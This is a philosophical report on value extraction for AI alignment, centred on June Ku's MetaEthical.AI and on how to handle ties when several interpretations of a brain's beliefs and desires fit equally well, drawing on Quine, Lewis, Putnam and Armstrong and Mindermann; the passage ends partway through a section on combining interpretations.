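# Combining the values extracted from a brain when several interpretations of it are equally good

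## How a procedure would read values off a brain

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on the right values. It has a technical part, which is how to give a system the values its makers have chosen, and a normative part, which is what those values should be. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that human preferences are not a safe answer to the normative question, because humanity's moral record suggests that AI aligned with those preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

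Most methods for giving an AI a person's values use written instructions or infer what people want from their choices and their ratings of the AI's answers. Instructions leave things out, and choices come from mistakes, habits and false beliefs as well as from values. An observer often can't tell which. A few proposals therefore start from the brain itself. A *value-extraction procedure* takes a causal model of a person's brain and returns a utility function for that person, which ranks possible worlds and records how strongly the person prefers one to another. The AI then uses that function as its goal.

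Any such procedure has to determine what the states inside the brain represent. If two interpretations do equally well on every test the procedure applies but lead to different utility functions, what should the AI aim at? Hardly anyone has written on this exact question, which becomes precise only once someone has specified a procedure in detail.

The case for examining the brain itself is that behaviour reveals so little. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of computer model of a brain. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation does so by reproducing the causal processes behind them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most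 likely invent a plausible answer, because the diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. The example is about memory, but it also applies to values. A diary full of visits to a sick father is consistent with love, duty or fear of gossip, whereas an emulation would contain whatever actually caused the visits.

Data recorded from a brain would contain the person's values as patterns of electrical activity, without labels to show which patterns are wishes. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is meant to supply those labels.

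### Finding the decision algorithm

Ku, who came to the problem from academic philosophy, released the proposal in 2019 as code in a set-theoretic programming language. An outline in English followed, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* reproduces its upper levels. A talk on the intuitions behind the proposal came in 2021.

Ku's procedure starts from a causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. A causal model, a notion Ku takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, consists of variables and rules for how each depends on the others, so that one can work out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. This matters because the procedure looks at how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, including the great majority that the person will never meet.

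Next comes the search for the *decision algorithm*, a description of the brain as a system with credences (degrees of belief), preferences and choices, matched to its physical states. The match has to meet a formal condition. Let *T* be the rule that takes the brain from one physical state to the next, *D* the rule that takes the algorithm from one decision state to the next, and *f* the translation of brain states into decision states. In a simplified notation, the condition is that for every brain state *b*

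*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*)).

Running the brain for one step and then translating its state must give the same result as translating its state first and then running the algorithm for one step. For example, imagine a brain that cycles through four physical states, A, B, C, D and back to A. If we translate A and C as "deliberating" and B and D as "acting", every deliberating state leads to an acting one and vice versa, so a two-state algorithm matches the brain. If we instead translate A and B as "deliberating" and C and D as "acting", the match fails, because A leads to another deliberating state while B leads to an acting one, and no single rule for what follows "deliberating" covers both.

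The condition rules out a lot, but nowhere near enough. An exact copy of the brain with new names for its states always passes. So does an algorithm with one state that never changes. (Our four-state brain also passes with the two labels swapped.) Ku therefore defines the brain's decision algorithm as the candidate that "best satisfies" a list of further desiderata:

- It compresses the brain's causal transition function, the rule *T* above, to a high degree. The copy with new names fails here, since it is as long as the original.
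- It is probabilistically coherent. A candidate on which someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 loses marks, and so does one whose credences clash with the causal models that the algorithm itself represents.
- It is instrumentally rational, meaning that its choices serve its preferences given its beliefs. If a woman takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, and believes what everyone believes about umbrellas, then a wish to stay dry does better as an explanation than a wish to get soaked.
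- It is ambitious: it explains as much of the brain as it can. The one-state algorithm is beautifully short and explains nothing.

The list draws on two ideas from philosophy. David Chalmers has given an account of when a physical system implements a computation, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Ku combines them, using Dennett's stance to help specify which roles a physical state must play to count as a belief or a desire. The demand for coherence and rationality is a version of what philosophers call the principle of charity. In a discussion about consciousness, Ku states the principle in terms of truth, saying that if we can interpret a person either as speaking falsely nearly all the time or as often speaking truly, we need a compelling reason to choose the first interpretation.

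Real people are forgetful and inconsistent, so the desiderata will conflict. A candidate that portrays the person as more rational may have to leave more of her behaviour unexplained, and one that explains every slip may be long and inelegant. Ku lists the desiderata in the summary without weighting them. Any working version would need weights, which would set how much compression a given amount of coherence is worth, or some other way of comparing candidates.

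### Saying what the variables stand for

Suppose the search has produced a decision algorithm, and one of its variables behaves like a strong preference. We still need to determine what the preference is for. An *interpretation* specifies what each variable in the algorithm stands for in the world.

Ku builds content from the bottom up. The simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. The procedure may assign richer content only if doing so explains more, as when a person's reasoning makes better sense if one of her variables means "the cause of these sensations" rather than "these sensations". Ku's example of such evidence is reasoning that obeys Pearl's axioms for causal models. Suppose someone expects an apple to stay on the table when she shuts her eyes, and would look for a thief if it were gone when she opened them. Her reasoning is better explained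 as being about the apple and what acts on it than as being about sensations alone. Starting from sense data, logic and causal description, the procedure can build up to concepts of apples, neighbours and perhaps justice.

On the causal theory of reference, an old rival to this approach, a mental state gets its content from whatever in the world stands in the right causal relation to it. A thermostat illustrates the theory's appeal. The same metal strip bends with the temperature whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, so you can't tell from the strip alone whether the device is meant to warm the room or cool it. Ku accepts that people refer to outside things, but holds that reasoning inside the head makes this possible. This position, called neo-descriptivism, gives each concept an *intension*, roughly a function from possible worlds to the things the concept picks out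 in them. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals in the actual world, but they differ in meaning because in some other possible world an animal has one organ without the other. For an AI that will push the world into states nobody has seen before, what a concept picks out in other possible worlds matters most.

### From present wants to a goal

Ku wants the AI to act on an idealized version of people's wants rather than on their present wants, which gives the proposal an answer of sorts to Dale and Saad. *Idealization* replaces a person's present values with those they would reach by better reasoning. In MetaEthical.AI, the standard of "better" comes from the person. A decision algorithm can have higher-order preferences, which concern what to value or how to decide rather than what to do, and idealization follows these. Ku is officially neutral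 on what these preferences are in human beings, but unofficially suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments have been adjusted until they fit together.

At first Ku tried to extract the person's higher-order criteria and apply them directly to her values, but brains turned out to be too messy for that. The later version simulates all the ways she might go on from here, called continuations, and combines the utility functions they end up with. How much each continuation counts depends on how good its decisions are by her own higher-order criteria, how likely it is, and how far it has stayed free of distortion, which Ku calls agential identity.

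A smoker might hold that her wants should survive full information. In one continuation, she reads the medical evidence and stops valuing cigarettes. In another, a stroke leaves her indifferent to her children. Only the first change came about by satisfying a standard of hers, so the second continuation should count for little. This weighting is meant to keep the resulting values hers rather than those of what Ku calls "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

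In the discussion below the 2019 summary, a reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, which raises the question of how the procedure can identify distortions. Ku replies that a distortion is any change in value that the person's higher-order criteria don't govern, and expects noise, bias and mere association to be examples. This definition is clear, but it makes the idealization depend on the interpretation, because the procedure can't apply a criterion before determining what the criterion is about.

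The utility function read off a brain is still expressed in that brain's private vocabulary. Two parents may have the same inner sentence, "My child is safe", but it refers to a different child for each of them. So Ku restates each utility function extensionally, in terms of the events in the world that its expressions refer to. In this report, *extracted utility function* means the restated function that the procedure derives from one interpretation. A social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's utilities into one collective ranking, then combines the functions of different people. Ku likens the outcome to a centre of gravity among them.

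A reader of the summary pointed out a gap in that last step. An ordinary ranking puts the best, middling and worst outcomes in order, but it doesn't show whether the middling one is preferable to an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed, and said that the rankings would have to cover lotteries as well as outcomes. The reader also noted that the compromise depends on how the world is divided into outcomes. For the initial version, Ku assumed that this division was given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI's own model of the world.

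### What the procedure takes for granted

The procedure assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the brains in it, as Ku acknowledges. Ku adds that whole-brain emulations would probably suffice in place of the oracle. The only part Ku knows to be uncomputable is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and Ku thinks a finite approximation could replace it. The rest should be computable in principle, in what Ku calls "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. At one point, about 42 percent of the code's procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the easier ones, and Ku expected bugs in the others.

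The input is also a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. In September 2026 Google Research published a full wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. Mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain at that level of detail is far beyond current reach, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* (tempo.com, 2026).

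Ku defends this approach by arguing that a definition of the target is useful before anyone can compute it. A practical system would guess at people's values from whatever human data it had, but it would still need an accurate concept of what it was guessing at. That seems right, and it is also why a gap in the definition is worth worrying about. More computing power and better scans would improve the guess, but they can't supply a target that the definition fails to specify.

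### When two candidates tie

The procedure may not cover ties between interpretations. Ku writes of *the* decision algorithm that best satisfies the desiderata, which presupposes that there is exactly one, and the 2019 summary has no rule for two candidates that do equally well. A later step combines many continuations of a person into one utility function, but only after the procedure has chosen that person's decision algorithm.

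An interpretation is *admissible* if no other interpretation beats it once all the procedure's constraints have been applied. *Content indeterminacy* occurs when several interpretations are admissible and no further fact makes one of them correct. Whether this happens in real brains is disputed. Content indeterminacy is also easy to mistake for two more familiar conditions.

The first is ordinary uncertainty, where one interpretation is right but nobody knows which. For example, a scan might miss a circuit in Ana's brain that would show whether she wants her old dog to live long or to live without pain. Such cases are common in neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often can't determine a unique set of parameters for a model of a brain, and that researchers need experiments that deliberately disturb the neurons. More data would help, so it makes sense to collect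 it and, in the meantime, to give each interpretation a probability of being right.

With indeterminacy, there is no missing information to find. The scan of Ana's brain is complete, and "live long" and "live without pain" fit it equally well by every legitimate test. One can still attach a number to each reading, but the number can't be the probability that the reading is correct, because neither reading is uniquely correct. Anyone who proposes such numbers needs to explain what else they mean.

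Conflict is different again because it arises under a single interpretation. Ana definitely wants her dog to live long and definitely wants it to be free of pain, and the vet has offered an operation that would give the dog another year but involve a painful recovery. The strengths of the two wishes in her utility function may already settle the choice. If they don't, her own views about how to make such decisions may, and Ku's simulated continuations are a way to find out what those views imply. An AI that mistook indeterminacy for conflict would attribute two wishes to Ana when she has one, and would look for a trade-off between them that she may never have made.

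A tie between two interpretations doesn't prove that the content is indeterminate, because the designer may have left out a constraint that would have shown which one is right. Ku's functionalism leaves limited room for this explanation, however. On that view, a physical state counts as a belief or a desire when it plays the right role. A missing constraint could still matter, since it might capture part of the role that the listed desiderata overlook. But if two interpretations describe the whole role equally well, then for a functionalist nothing else could make one of them the true one.

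## Why several interpretations of the same brain can be equally good

Arguments that content can be indeterminate go back at least to 1960, when the philosopher W. V. O. Quine claimed that nothing in a speaker's behaviour settles what her words refer to. Most of these arguments concern language or belief, and none was designed for value extraction. Before using one here, we have to check whether the equally good interpretations lead to different utility functions. If they don't, the AI gets the same goal either way, and nobody has to choose between the interpretations.

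### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing at other animals, asking "Gavagai?" and noting whether the speaker agrees. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part" instead. Every test that supports one guess supports the other, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translator is right, so more evidence wouldn't settle the question, and this is content indeterminacy applied to words.

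Hilary Putnam later made the point far more general with an argument about permutations, and Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, proves a version that covers a very wide class of languages. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let φ be a one-to-one reshuffling of all the things there are, such as one that swaps London and Sydney and leaves everything else alone. Reinterpret each name *n* so that it refers to φ(*x*), where *x* is its old referent. Reinterpret each predicate *F* so that, at any world *w*, it applies to φ(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. Then:

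"*n* is *F*" is true at *w* on the new interpretation
if and only if the new *F* applies at *w* to φ(*x*),
if and only if the old *F* applies at *w* to *x*,
if and only if "*n* is *F*" is true at *w* on the old interpretation.

"London is rainy" is now about Sydney, but it is true at exactly the worlds where it was true before.

Now suppose that a procedure finds the inner sentences a person wants to be true, gives each a strength *u*ᵢ, and scores a world by adding up the strengths of those that hold there. With *t*ᵢ(*w*) equal to 1 if sentence *i* is true at *w* and 0 otherwise, the utility function is

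*U*(*w*) = Σ *u*ᵢ *t*ᵢ(*w*).

The permutation doesn't change any *t*ᵢ(*w*), so it doesn't change *U*(*w*) for any world. This also holds for any other rule that calculates *U*(*w*) from the truth values of the sentences at *w*. For example, suppose Peter wants his sister to recover from pneumonia. On a permuted interpretation, "my sister" refers to the Eiffel Tower, and "recovers" applies to the Tower in exactly the worlds where his sister gets better. His wish is therefore fulfilled in the same worlds as before, so an AI that pursued it would still call a doctor for his sister.

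The result holds only if the procedure evaluates whole sentences. A procedure that instead tried to benefit whatever "my sister" refers to would, under the reinterpretation, have an object in Paris painted rather than help the sister. The same caution applies to Quine's rabbits. If someone wants there to be as many gavagai as possible, the two translations could rank a few large rabbits and many small ones differently, unless the interpreter also adjusts the meaning of "as many as possible".

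Williams notes that the argument fails if sentences express structured propositions, which contain the objects they are about as parts, because a proposition about Sydney then differs from one about London. This difference matters a great deal to a theory of meaning, but a utility function over worlds ignores it. Schwarz points out in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* that Putnam's main claim went further, and was that we can reinterpret almost any false theory so that it comes out true. This kind of reinterpretation does change the worlds at which the theory's sentences are true. An AI that reinterpreted Peter's thoughts this way might decide that his sister had "recovered" already.

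### Trading belief against desire

A person's choices depend on expected utility, which multiplies how likely she thinks each outcome is by how much she wants it. Different credences and utilities can give the same product. For example, a credence of 0.5 in an outcome with utility 10 contributes 5, and so does a credence of 0.25 in an outcome with utility 20.

Tomás, an invented farmer, is thinking about flood defences that would save his house. On one interpretation, he thinks a flood is as likely as not and gives saving the house a utility of 10. On the other, he gives a flood one chance in four and saving the house a utility of 20. The defences are worth 5 to him either way. But his credences must add up to 1, so the second interpretation also raises his credence in a dry year from 0.5 to 0.75, and has to multiply all his dry-year utilities by two-thirds to compensate. In general, if *p*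 and *u* are the credences and utilities on one interpretation, we can pick any other credences *q* that give some probability to the same states and set

*v*(*o*, *s*) = *p*(*s*) *u*(*o*, *s*) / *q*(*s*)

for each outcome *o* and state *s*. Every expected utility then stays the same, provided that Tomás's options don't affect whether it floods.

This tie does change the extracted utility function. Tomás would make the same choices on both interpretations, but the AI would act differently for him. Suppose the AI knows from a better forecast that the chance of a flood is only 0.1, and that it can either build the defences or repair Tomás's tractor. On the first interpretation, the repair is worth 1.5 whatever the weather and the defences are worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the AI repairs the tractor. On the second, the repair is worth 3 in a flood and 1 in a dry year, which averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 ×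 1 = 1.2, and the defences are worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the AI builds the defences.

Watching him respond to news doesn't help us choose between the interpretations. If he hears a forecast that is three times as likely before a flood as before a dry year, his credence in a flood rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on the first interpretation and from 0.25 to 0.5 on the second. The defences are then worth 7.5 on the first and 10 on the second, and the tractor is worth 1.5 and 2. Both values are higher on the second interpretation by the same factor of four-thirds, so the two interpretations still give the same ranking.

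Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* identifies a related gap in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. It challenges the hope that representation theorems are enough to interpret someone. A representation theorem proves that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility with some set of credences and utilities. The theorem for Jeffrey's theory normally leaves more than one such set, and the sets can differ even on which of two propositions she thinks is more probable. In the paper's example, Karla considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. She may well think the Copenhagen one is more probable, but we can't tell this from her preferences.

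They argue that anyone who relies on the existing theorems faces a trilemma. Some theorems, such as Jeffrey's, leave the interpretation underdetermined. Others give a unique answer but require preferences that no real person has. For Jeffrey's theory, one such requirement is that for everything Karla considers, there is something she prefers to it, without limit. The remaining theorems need information about her preferences that nobody could infer from the physical facts.

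In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) replies on behalf of David Lewis, whose theory of interpretation is the main target. According to Elliott, Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires, and the theorems suggest that they usually don't. Lewis also used the evidence a person has received, how she would have responded to other evidence, and limits on what it makes sense for anyone to believe or want. This seems a fair defence, but in Tomás's case it depends on those limits, because both interpretations fit his responses to all possible forecasts. To choose between them, we need some assumption about what he could reasonably have believed before the forecasts, or about which of his utilities should stay the same in wet and dry years.

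The scan might show one quantity in Tomás's brain that goes up with every gloomy forecast and a separate one that goes up when he renovates the house. We could then tell which is the credence and which is the desire, but not whether a given level of the credence stands for even odds or for one to three, since the forecast in our example triples the odds on either scale. A preference for short descriptions might help, because the second interpretation needs an extra rule that makes a working tractor worth three times as much in a flood, but a tractor may really matter more to Tomás in a flood.

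### Good planners and terrible ones

So far, every interpretation has treated Tomás as rational. If we allow that people make mistakes, many more interpretations fit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function *R*, which records what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. A planner and reward function fit her if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper shows that even if an observer knows the policy perfectly, any reward function can be part of a pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

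Suppose Nadia waters her tomatoes every evening. Perhaps she wants them to grow and knows how to look after them. But these pairs fit her just as well:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply makes her water tomatoes.
- She wants each action for its own sake at the moment she does it. The reward is 1 for whatever she is about to do and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the highest reward on offer.
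- She wants the tomatoes dead, and has an unfailing gift for choosing the worst means to her ends.

The last pair is the most alarming, because an AI that adopted its reversed reward would pull up Nadia's tomatoes. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that does with a reward function what *p* would do with the opposite reward function. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so the reversed pair fits whenever the original does.

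Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity, as Ku does, by Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that fits Nadia is enough to regenerate her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs on which she wants nothing, or wants each action for its own sake, come close to this minimum. A realistic account of what she wants is more complex because it also has to describe all her weaknesses. Reversing that account adds only two minus signs. With no assumptions about the planner, an AI can't even guarantee a small shortfall. Whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which we can't get from observation alone.

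Their observer sees only behaviour, but a value-extraction procedure has access to the whole brain, which helps rule out the empty pairs. If Nadia's brain considers what a heatwave would do to the plants, compares a few options and picks one, then a decision algorithm with no wants in it leaves that activity unexplained. Ku's demand that the algorithm be ambitious would count against it. The pair that rewards each action for its own sake does badly for a similar reason, because it gives no role to her thoughts about next week's weather.

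A brain scan alone can't rule out the reversed pair. A scan might show two quantities, one for each option, and a circuit that picks the option with the larger quantity. We can call the quantities "value" and the circuit "choose the best", or call them "disvalue" and the circuit "choose the worst". Both labellings match every step the brain takes. Ku's requirement of instrumental rationality, that choices should serve preferences, rules out the second. This requirement is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, but Ku can reply that it is part of what "preference" means, because a state that reliably steers someone away from a thing isn't a desire for that thing.

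I find that reply convincing for a complete reversal, but much less so for a partial one. Nadia also never rings her brother. She may not want to talk to him, or she may want to but dread it. A rule that always favoured rationality would choose the first explanation, and would likewise interpret all her bad habits as rational. Elliott notes that Lewis warned against this sort of over-rationalizing, since ordinary people expect one another to be only roughly rational.

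### Near causes and distant ones

Lena wants her husband to be happy. When he is, he smiles, light from his face reaches her eyes, and a certain state arises in her visual cortex. That state could represent his happiness, his smile, the light or the activity in her cortex, since all of them reliably occur with it. If these interpretations were equally good, the choice between them would matter, because on one an AI acting on her values should look after her husband, and on another it could give her a screen that convincingly shows him smiling.

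Quine described what prompts a speaker to say "Gavagai" as patterns of light on the eye rather than as rabbits, because he thought all our information about the world arrives through the senses. Lewis instead used causes outside the body. As Elliott explains, Lewis thought that a state typically caused by round things is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also has the right effects. It should lead to beliefs about a thing that is still there a moment later, and to the behaviour we'd expect of someone with those beliefs.

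Ku's account of reference, on which a person comes to refer to outside things by reasoning about causes, offers another way to explain how Lena refers to her husband rather than to the light. "The cause of these sensations" fits every link in the causal chain, but causal reasoning can narrow this down. If Lena treats what she sees, what she hears and what she feels when he takes her hand as effects of one thing, that thing could be her husband but not the pattern on her retina, which doesn't cause the sounds.

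Another possible interpretation is that Lena wants no sign of his unhappiness ever to reach her. She would be upset to learn that the smiles were fake, which suggests that she doesn't merely want smiles, but she could only learn this through her senses. This interpretation therefore fits her response to every possible input, including the input that reveals the screen. It is a clumsy description of a simple wish, and her reasoning is about him. These are good reasons to reject it, but they come from constraints on interpretation, not from the scan.

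In a comment on Ku's summary, Charlie Steiner described how a new superintelligence might read different values into much the same brain, depending on the brain's surroundings. If the first human it met had electrodes stimulating the pleasure centres, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it met our ancestors first, it might conclude that humans value nutritious food or healthy babies.

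### Criteria without agreed weights

Two interpretations would get exactly the same score only by coincidence. Ties are much more likely when there are several criteria and no rule for weighting them.

For example, suppose Ivan has spent a year trying to get a driver jailed for running over his dog. One interpretation is that he wants revenge. This gives a short description of his brain but makes several of his beliefs inconsistent. Another is that he wants to protect other people's dogs, which is more coherent but takes longer to describe. Say revenge scores 8 for compression and 5 for coherence, and protection scores 6 and 7. If compression gets a weight *w* and coherence gets 1 − *w*, the totals are 5 + 3*w* for revenge and 7 − *w* for protection. Revenge scores higher if *w* is above 0.5, and protection scores higher if it is below. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally legitimate,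 both interpretations are admissible. But they give different utility functions. Once the driver has lost his licence and can't hurt another dog, only the revenge interpretation still favours jail.

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, holds that if the best interpretations of a person are "tied or incomparable", the person's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that those interpretations conflict. He adds that interpretations can also conflict over which group to compare the person with. Lewis held that a state's meaning depends on what it does in most members of a person's kind, and he compared people to pocket calculators. If a hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17 in working calculators of one model, it means the same in a defective calculator of that model, even if it doesn't do its usual job there. But people belong to many kinds at once. If a state normally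 causes avoidance in human beings but causes approach in people with Ivan's rare neurological condition, whether it counts as fear in him may depend on which group we use.

Simplicity is also partly arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference in length is bounded, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that the bound can be arbitrarily large. One could invent a language in which the correct account of Nadia is the single character "0" and every rival account is enormously long. That language is clearly unreasonable, but what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. So if revenge is 40 bits shorter than protection in one reasonable language and 40 bits longer in another, a preference for simplicity gives no reason to favor either interpretation, and Ku's procedure has the same problem.

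### Constraints that might break the ties

Lewis (1974) gave the best-known list of constraints in *Radical interpretation*. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his parts affect one another, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Those facts include everything physical about Karl's brain, so Lewis's problem is very close to Ku's.

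Two of Lewis's six principles deal directly with beliefs and desires. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's attitudes to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires him to believe and want roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led. The other four concern language. Truthfulness links what Karl says to what he believes. Generativity requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite set of rules. Under Manifestation, his beliefs should show in what he is disposed to say. The Triangle Principle requires his attitudes to come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. These four are less useful for extracting values than they look, because Lewis prefers to work out the attitudes first and the meanings afterwards. If Tomás says that a flood is "fifty-fifty", for example, we would need to know what he means before we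 could use it as evidence of what he believes.

Elliott explains that Lewis later reorganized the constraints into principles of fit and principles of humanity. The principles of fit concern causal roles. For example, an intention to raise a hand should normally make the hand go up. Lewis expected many interpretations to satisfy these principles. The principles of humanity then rule out attitudes that would make no sense in a human being. They limit what people can want for its own sake (Lewis's example of an unintelligible desire is craving a saucer of mud), what they can find plausible before they have evidence, and what their attitudes can be about.

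Lewis sets that last limit using natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. Green is fairly natural, but "grue" is not. On a common definition, a thing is grue if we examine it before some date and find it green, or if we don't examine it before then and it is blue. If Karl wants a long life, his behaviour so far may fit equally well with a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis thinks we should reject the second desire because of its content, however well it fits. This constraint is essential for an AI, since a gerrymandered desire could agree with the sensible one in every situation so far and differ from it in future ones. But it doesn't help with Lena or Ivan, because happiness and smiles are both natural enough, and so are revenge and protection.

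Charity is more powerful but also more dangerous. If it means making as many of a person's beliefs true as possible, it misinterprets people who are badly mistaken. Schwarz imagines that we are all brains in vats and that someone could reinterpret our words to make all our beliefs true. He thinks this would still be a misinterpretation, which seems right. Lewis's version, which interprets people as reasonable, avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that if three people with different desires and beliefs apply charity to Karla, each will interpret her differently. An engineer who thinks revenge is barbaric may sincerely conclude that Ivan only wants to protect dogs, and the AI would then pursue the engineer's values as if they were Ivan's.

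Steiner proposes a way to take the decision away from the engineer. Ku had said that we should attribute whatever content best explains a brain, and Steiner asked who the explanation is supposed to be better for. A being that could predict every particle in Karl's head from the laws of physics would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to him. Steiner would want to tell such a being, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". If Ivan's own standards for understanding people specify how much coherence matters, they could supply the missing weights, and perhaps a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

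We need to know Ivan's standards to choose an interpretation, but we can only learn them by interpreting him. Looking for an interpretation that comes out best by the standards it attributes to Ivan may not settle the choice, because there may be several such interpretations or none. Suppose the revenge interpretation attributes to him a taste for short explanations, and the protection interpretation attributes to him a high regard for coherence. Each then comes out best by the standards it attributes to him, and we still can't choose between them. If each instead attributes to him standards that favour the other, neither passes the test.

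Lewis saw a similar circle in his own theory. According to Schwarz, Lewis argued that we can't define natural properties as the ones that interest us, because we need the natural properties to find out what interests us. Schwarz replies that this reasoning applies only to the contents of the mind. Once we know those, we can use people's own sense of what is natural to settle the meanings of their words. A similar approach might save part of Steiner's idea. A procedure could first use impersonal constraints to determine a person's standards, then use those standards to decide whatever remained open. This would work if the impersonal constraints were enough to determine the standards.

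### How much indeterminacy is left?

Lewis conjectured, without proof, that at most one interpretation would satisfy his principles perfectly. Elliott notes that Lewis would have taken a second perfect interpretation to show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Lewis did accept mild indeterminacy, as in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief", where there may be no precise fact about whether the thief wants what he takes. But he rejected the idea that two radically different accounts of an ordinary person could be equally good.

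Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance Ku borrows, was much less troubled by ties between interpretations. He held that having beliefs and desires is just being predictable from that stance. On his view, two attributions can always tie for best, and there would then be no deeper fact about which one described the person's real beliefs. Davidson also accepted that many interpretations of a person could be equally acceptable, but he compared the difference between them to that between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Changing the scale of a utility function in that way is harmless because it leaves every preference, and every comparison between the strengths of preferences, unchanged. The two interpretations of Tomás don't differ in that way, because the second stretches his utilities in wet years and shrinks them in dry ones.

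Hattiangadi and Stefánsson would describe a tie differently from Lewis or Dennett. They assume that there is usually a fact about what Karla believes and wants. If even all the physical facts and constraints together do not settle the matter, then on their view interpretation has failed to find that fact. This would be the worst outcome for value extraction, because there would be a right answer that a causal model of the brain might not contain. Ku's functionalism rules out that possibility, but functionalism is itself disputed.

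Lewis's answer is useful advice to a designer, who should look for a missing constraint before accepting a tie. It is weaker as an argument that ties are rare, because we could say the same about any tie, including a real one. His conjecture is also about perfect interpretations, and nobody is coherent and rational enough to have one. For real people, Lewis's theory looks for the best compromise between the principles, and Elliott thinks there will probably be more than one. Even artificial neural networks, where researchers can inspect every connection, can have several equally accurate descriptions.

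Schwarz suspects that little indeterminacy would survive if we took account of everyone, actual and possible, who is in the same mental state. What remained might resemble the difference between adding and "quadding", an operation that gives the same results as addition except for very large numbers. That difference is tiny by ordinary standards, because everyday sums never involve numbers that large. But an extracted utility function has to rank every possible world, and a powerful AI could bring about some very strange ones. Lewis thought that our everyday understanding of minds leaves unusual cases largely unsettled, because most of them will never arise and so aren't worth working out in advance.

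## What is being combined, and at which step

Suppose the search for missing constraints is over and *n* interpretations of a person's brain are still admissible. Each interpretation *i* gives her a credence function *p*ᵢ and a utility function *u*ᵢ. The designers of the AI then have a set of pairs to deal with:

{(*p*₁, *u*₁), (*p*₂, *u*₂), …, (*p*ₙ, *u*ₙ)}

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) uses the same structure for the related problem of how someone should act when there is no fact about something she cares about, such as whether she would survive a drastic change to her body and mind. Each acceptable way of settling the question, which Williams calls a sharpening, gives one pair, and her state of mind is the set of all these pairs. In his main example, she definitely wishes to survive and it is indeterminate only whether she does, whereas in value extraction it is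 indeterminate which wish the person has. Williams thinks his treatment would also work when the wish is indeterminate, but he doesn't argue for this.

### Keeping beliefs and desires together

The same inner variable usually appears in a person's beliefs and in her desires, so reinterpreting it changes both. If we combine the credences from one interpretation with the utilities from another, we may describe someone who would choose differently than she would.

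Averaging credences and utilities separately causes similar trouble, as Tomás and his flood defences show. On the first interpretation, his credence in a flood was 0.5 and his utility for saving the house was 10. On the second, they were 0.25 and 20. Suppose his alternative is a new barn roof. On the first interpretation, the roof is worth 5.1 to him in any weather. On the second, it is worth 10.2 in a flood and 3.4 in a dry year. The defences then have an expected utility of 5 and the roof 5.1 on both interpretations, so he would choose the roof. After averaging, the chance of a flood is 0.375 and saving the house is worth 15. The defences now have an expected utility of about 5.63 and the roof about 5.53, so the averaged values favour the defences even though Tomás would choose the roof on either interpretation.

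Groups of people have the same difficulty. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that merge their members' beliefs in one step and their values in another. If such a group keeps every belief its members all share, and never picks one option when all of them prefer another, its beliefs must be those of one member.

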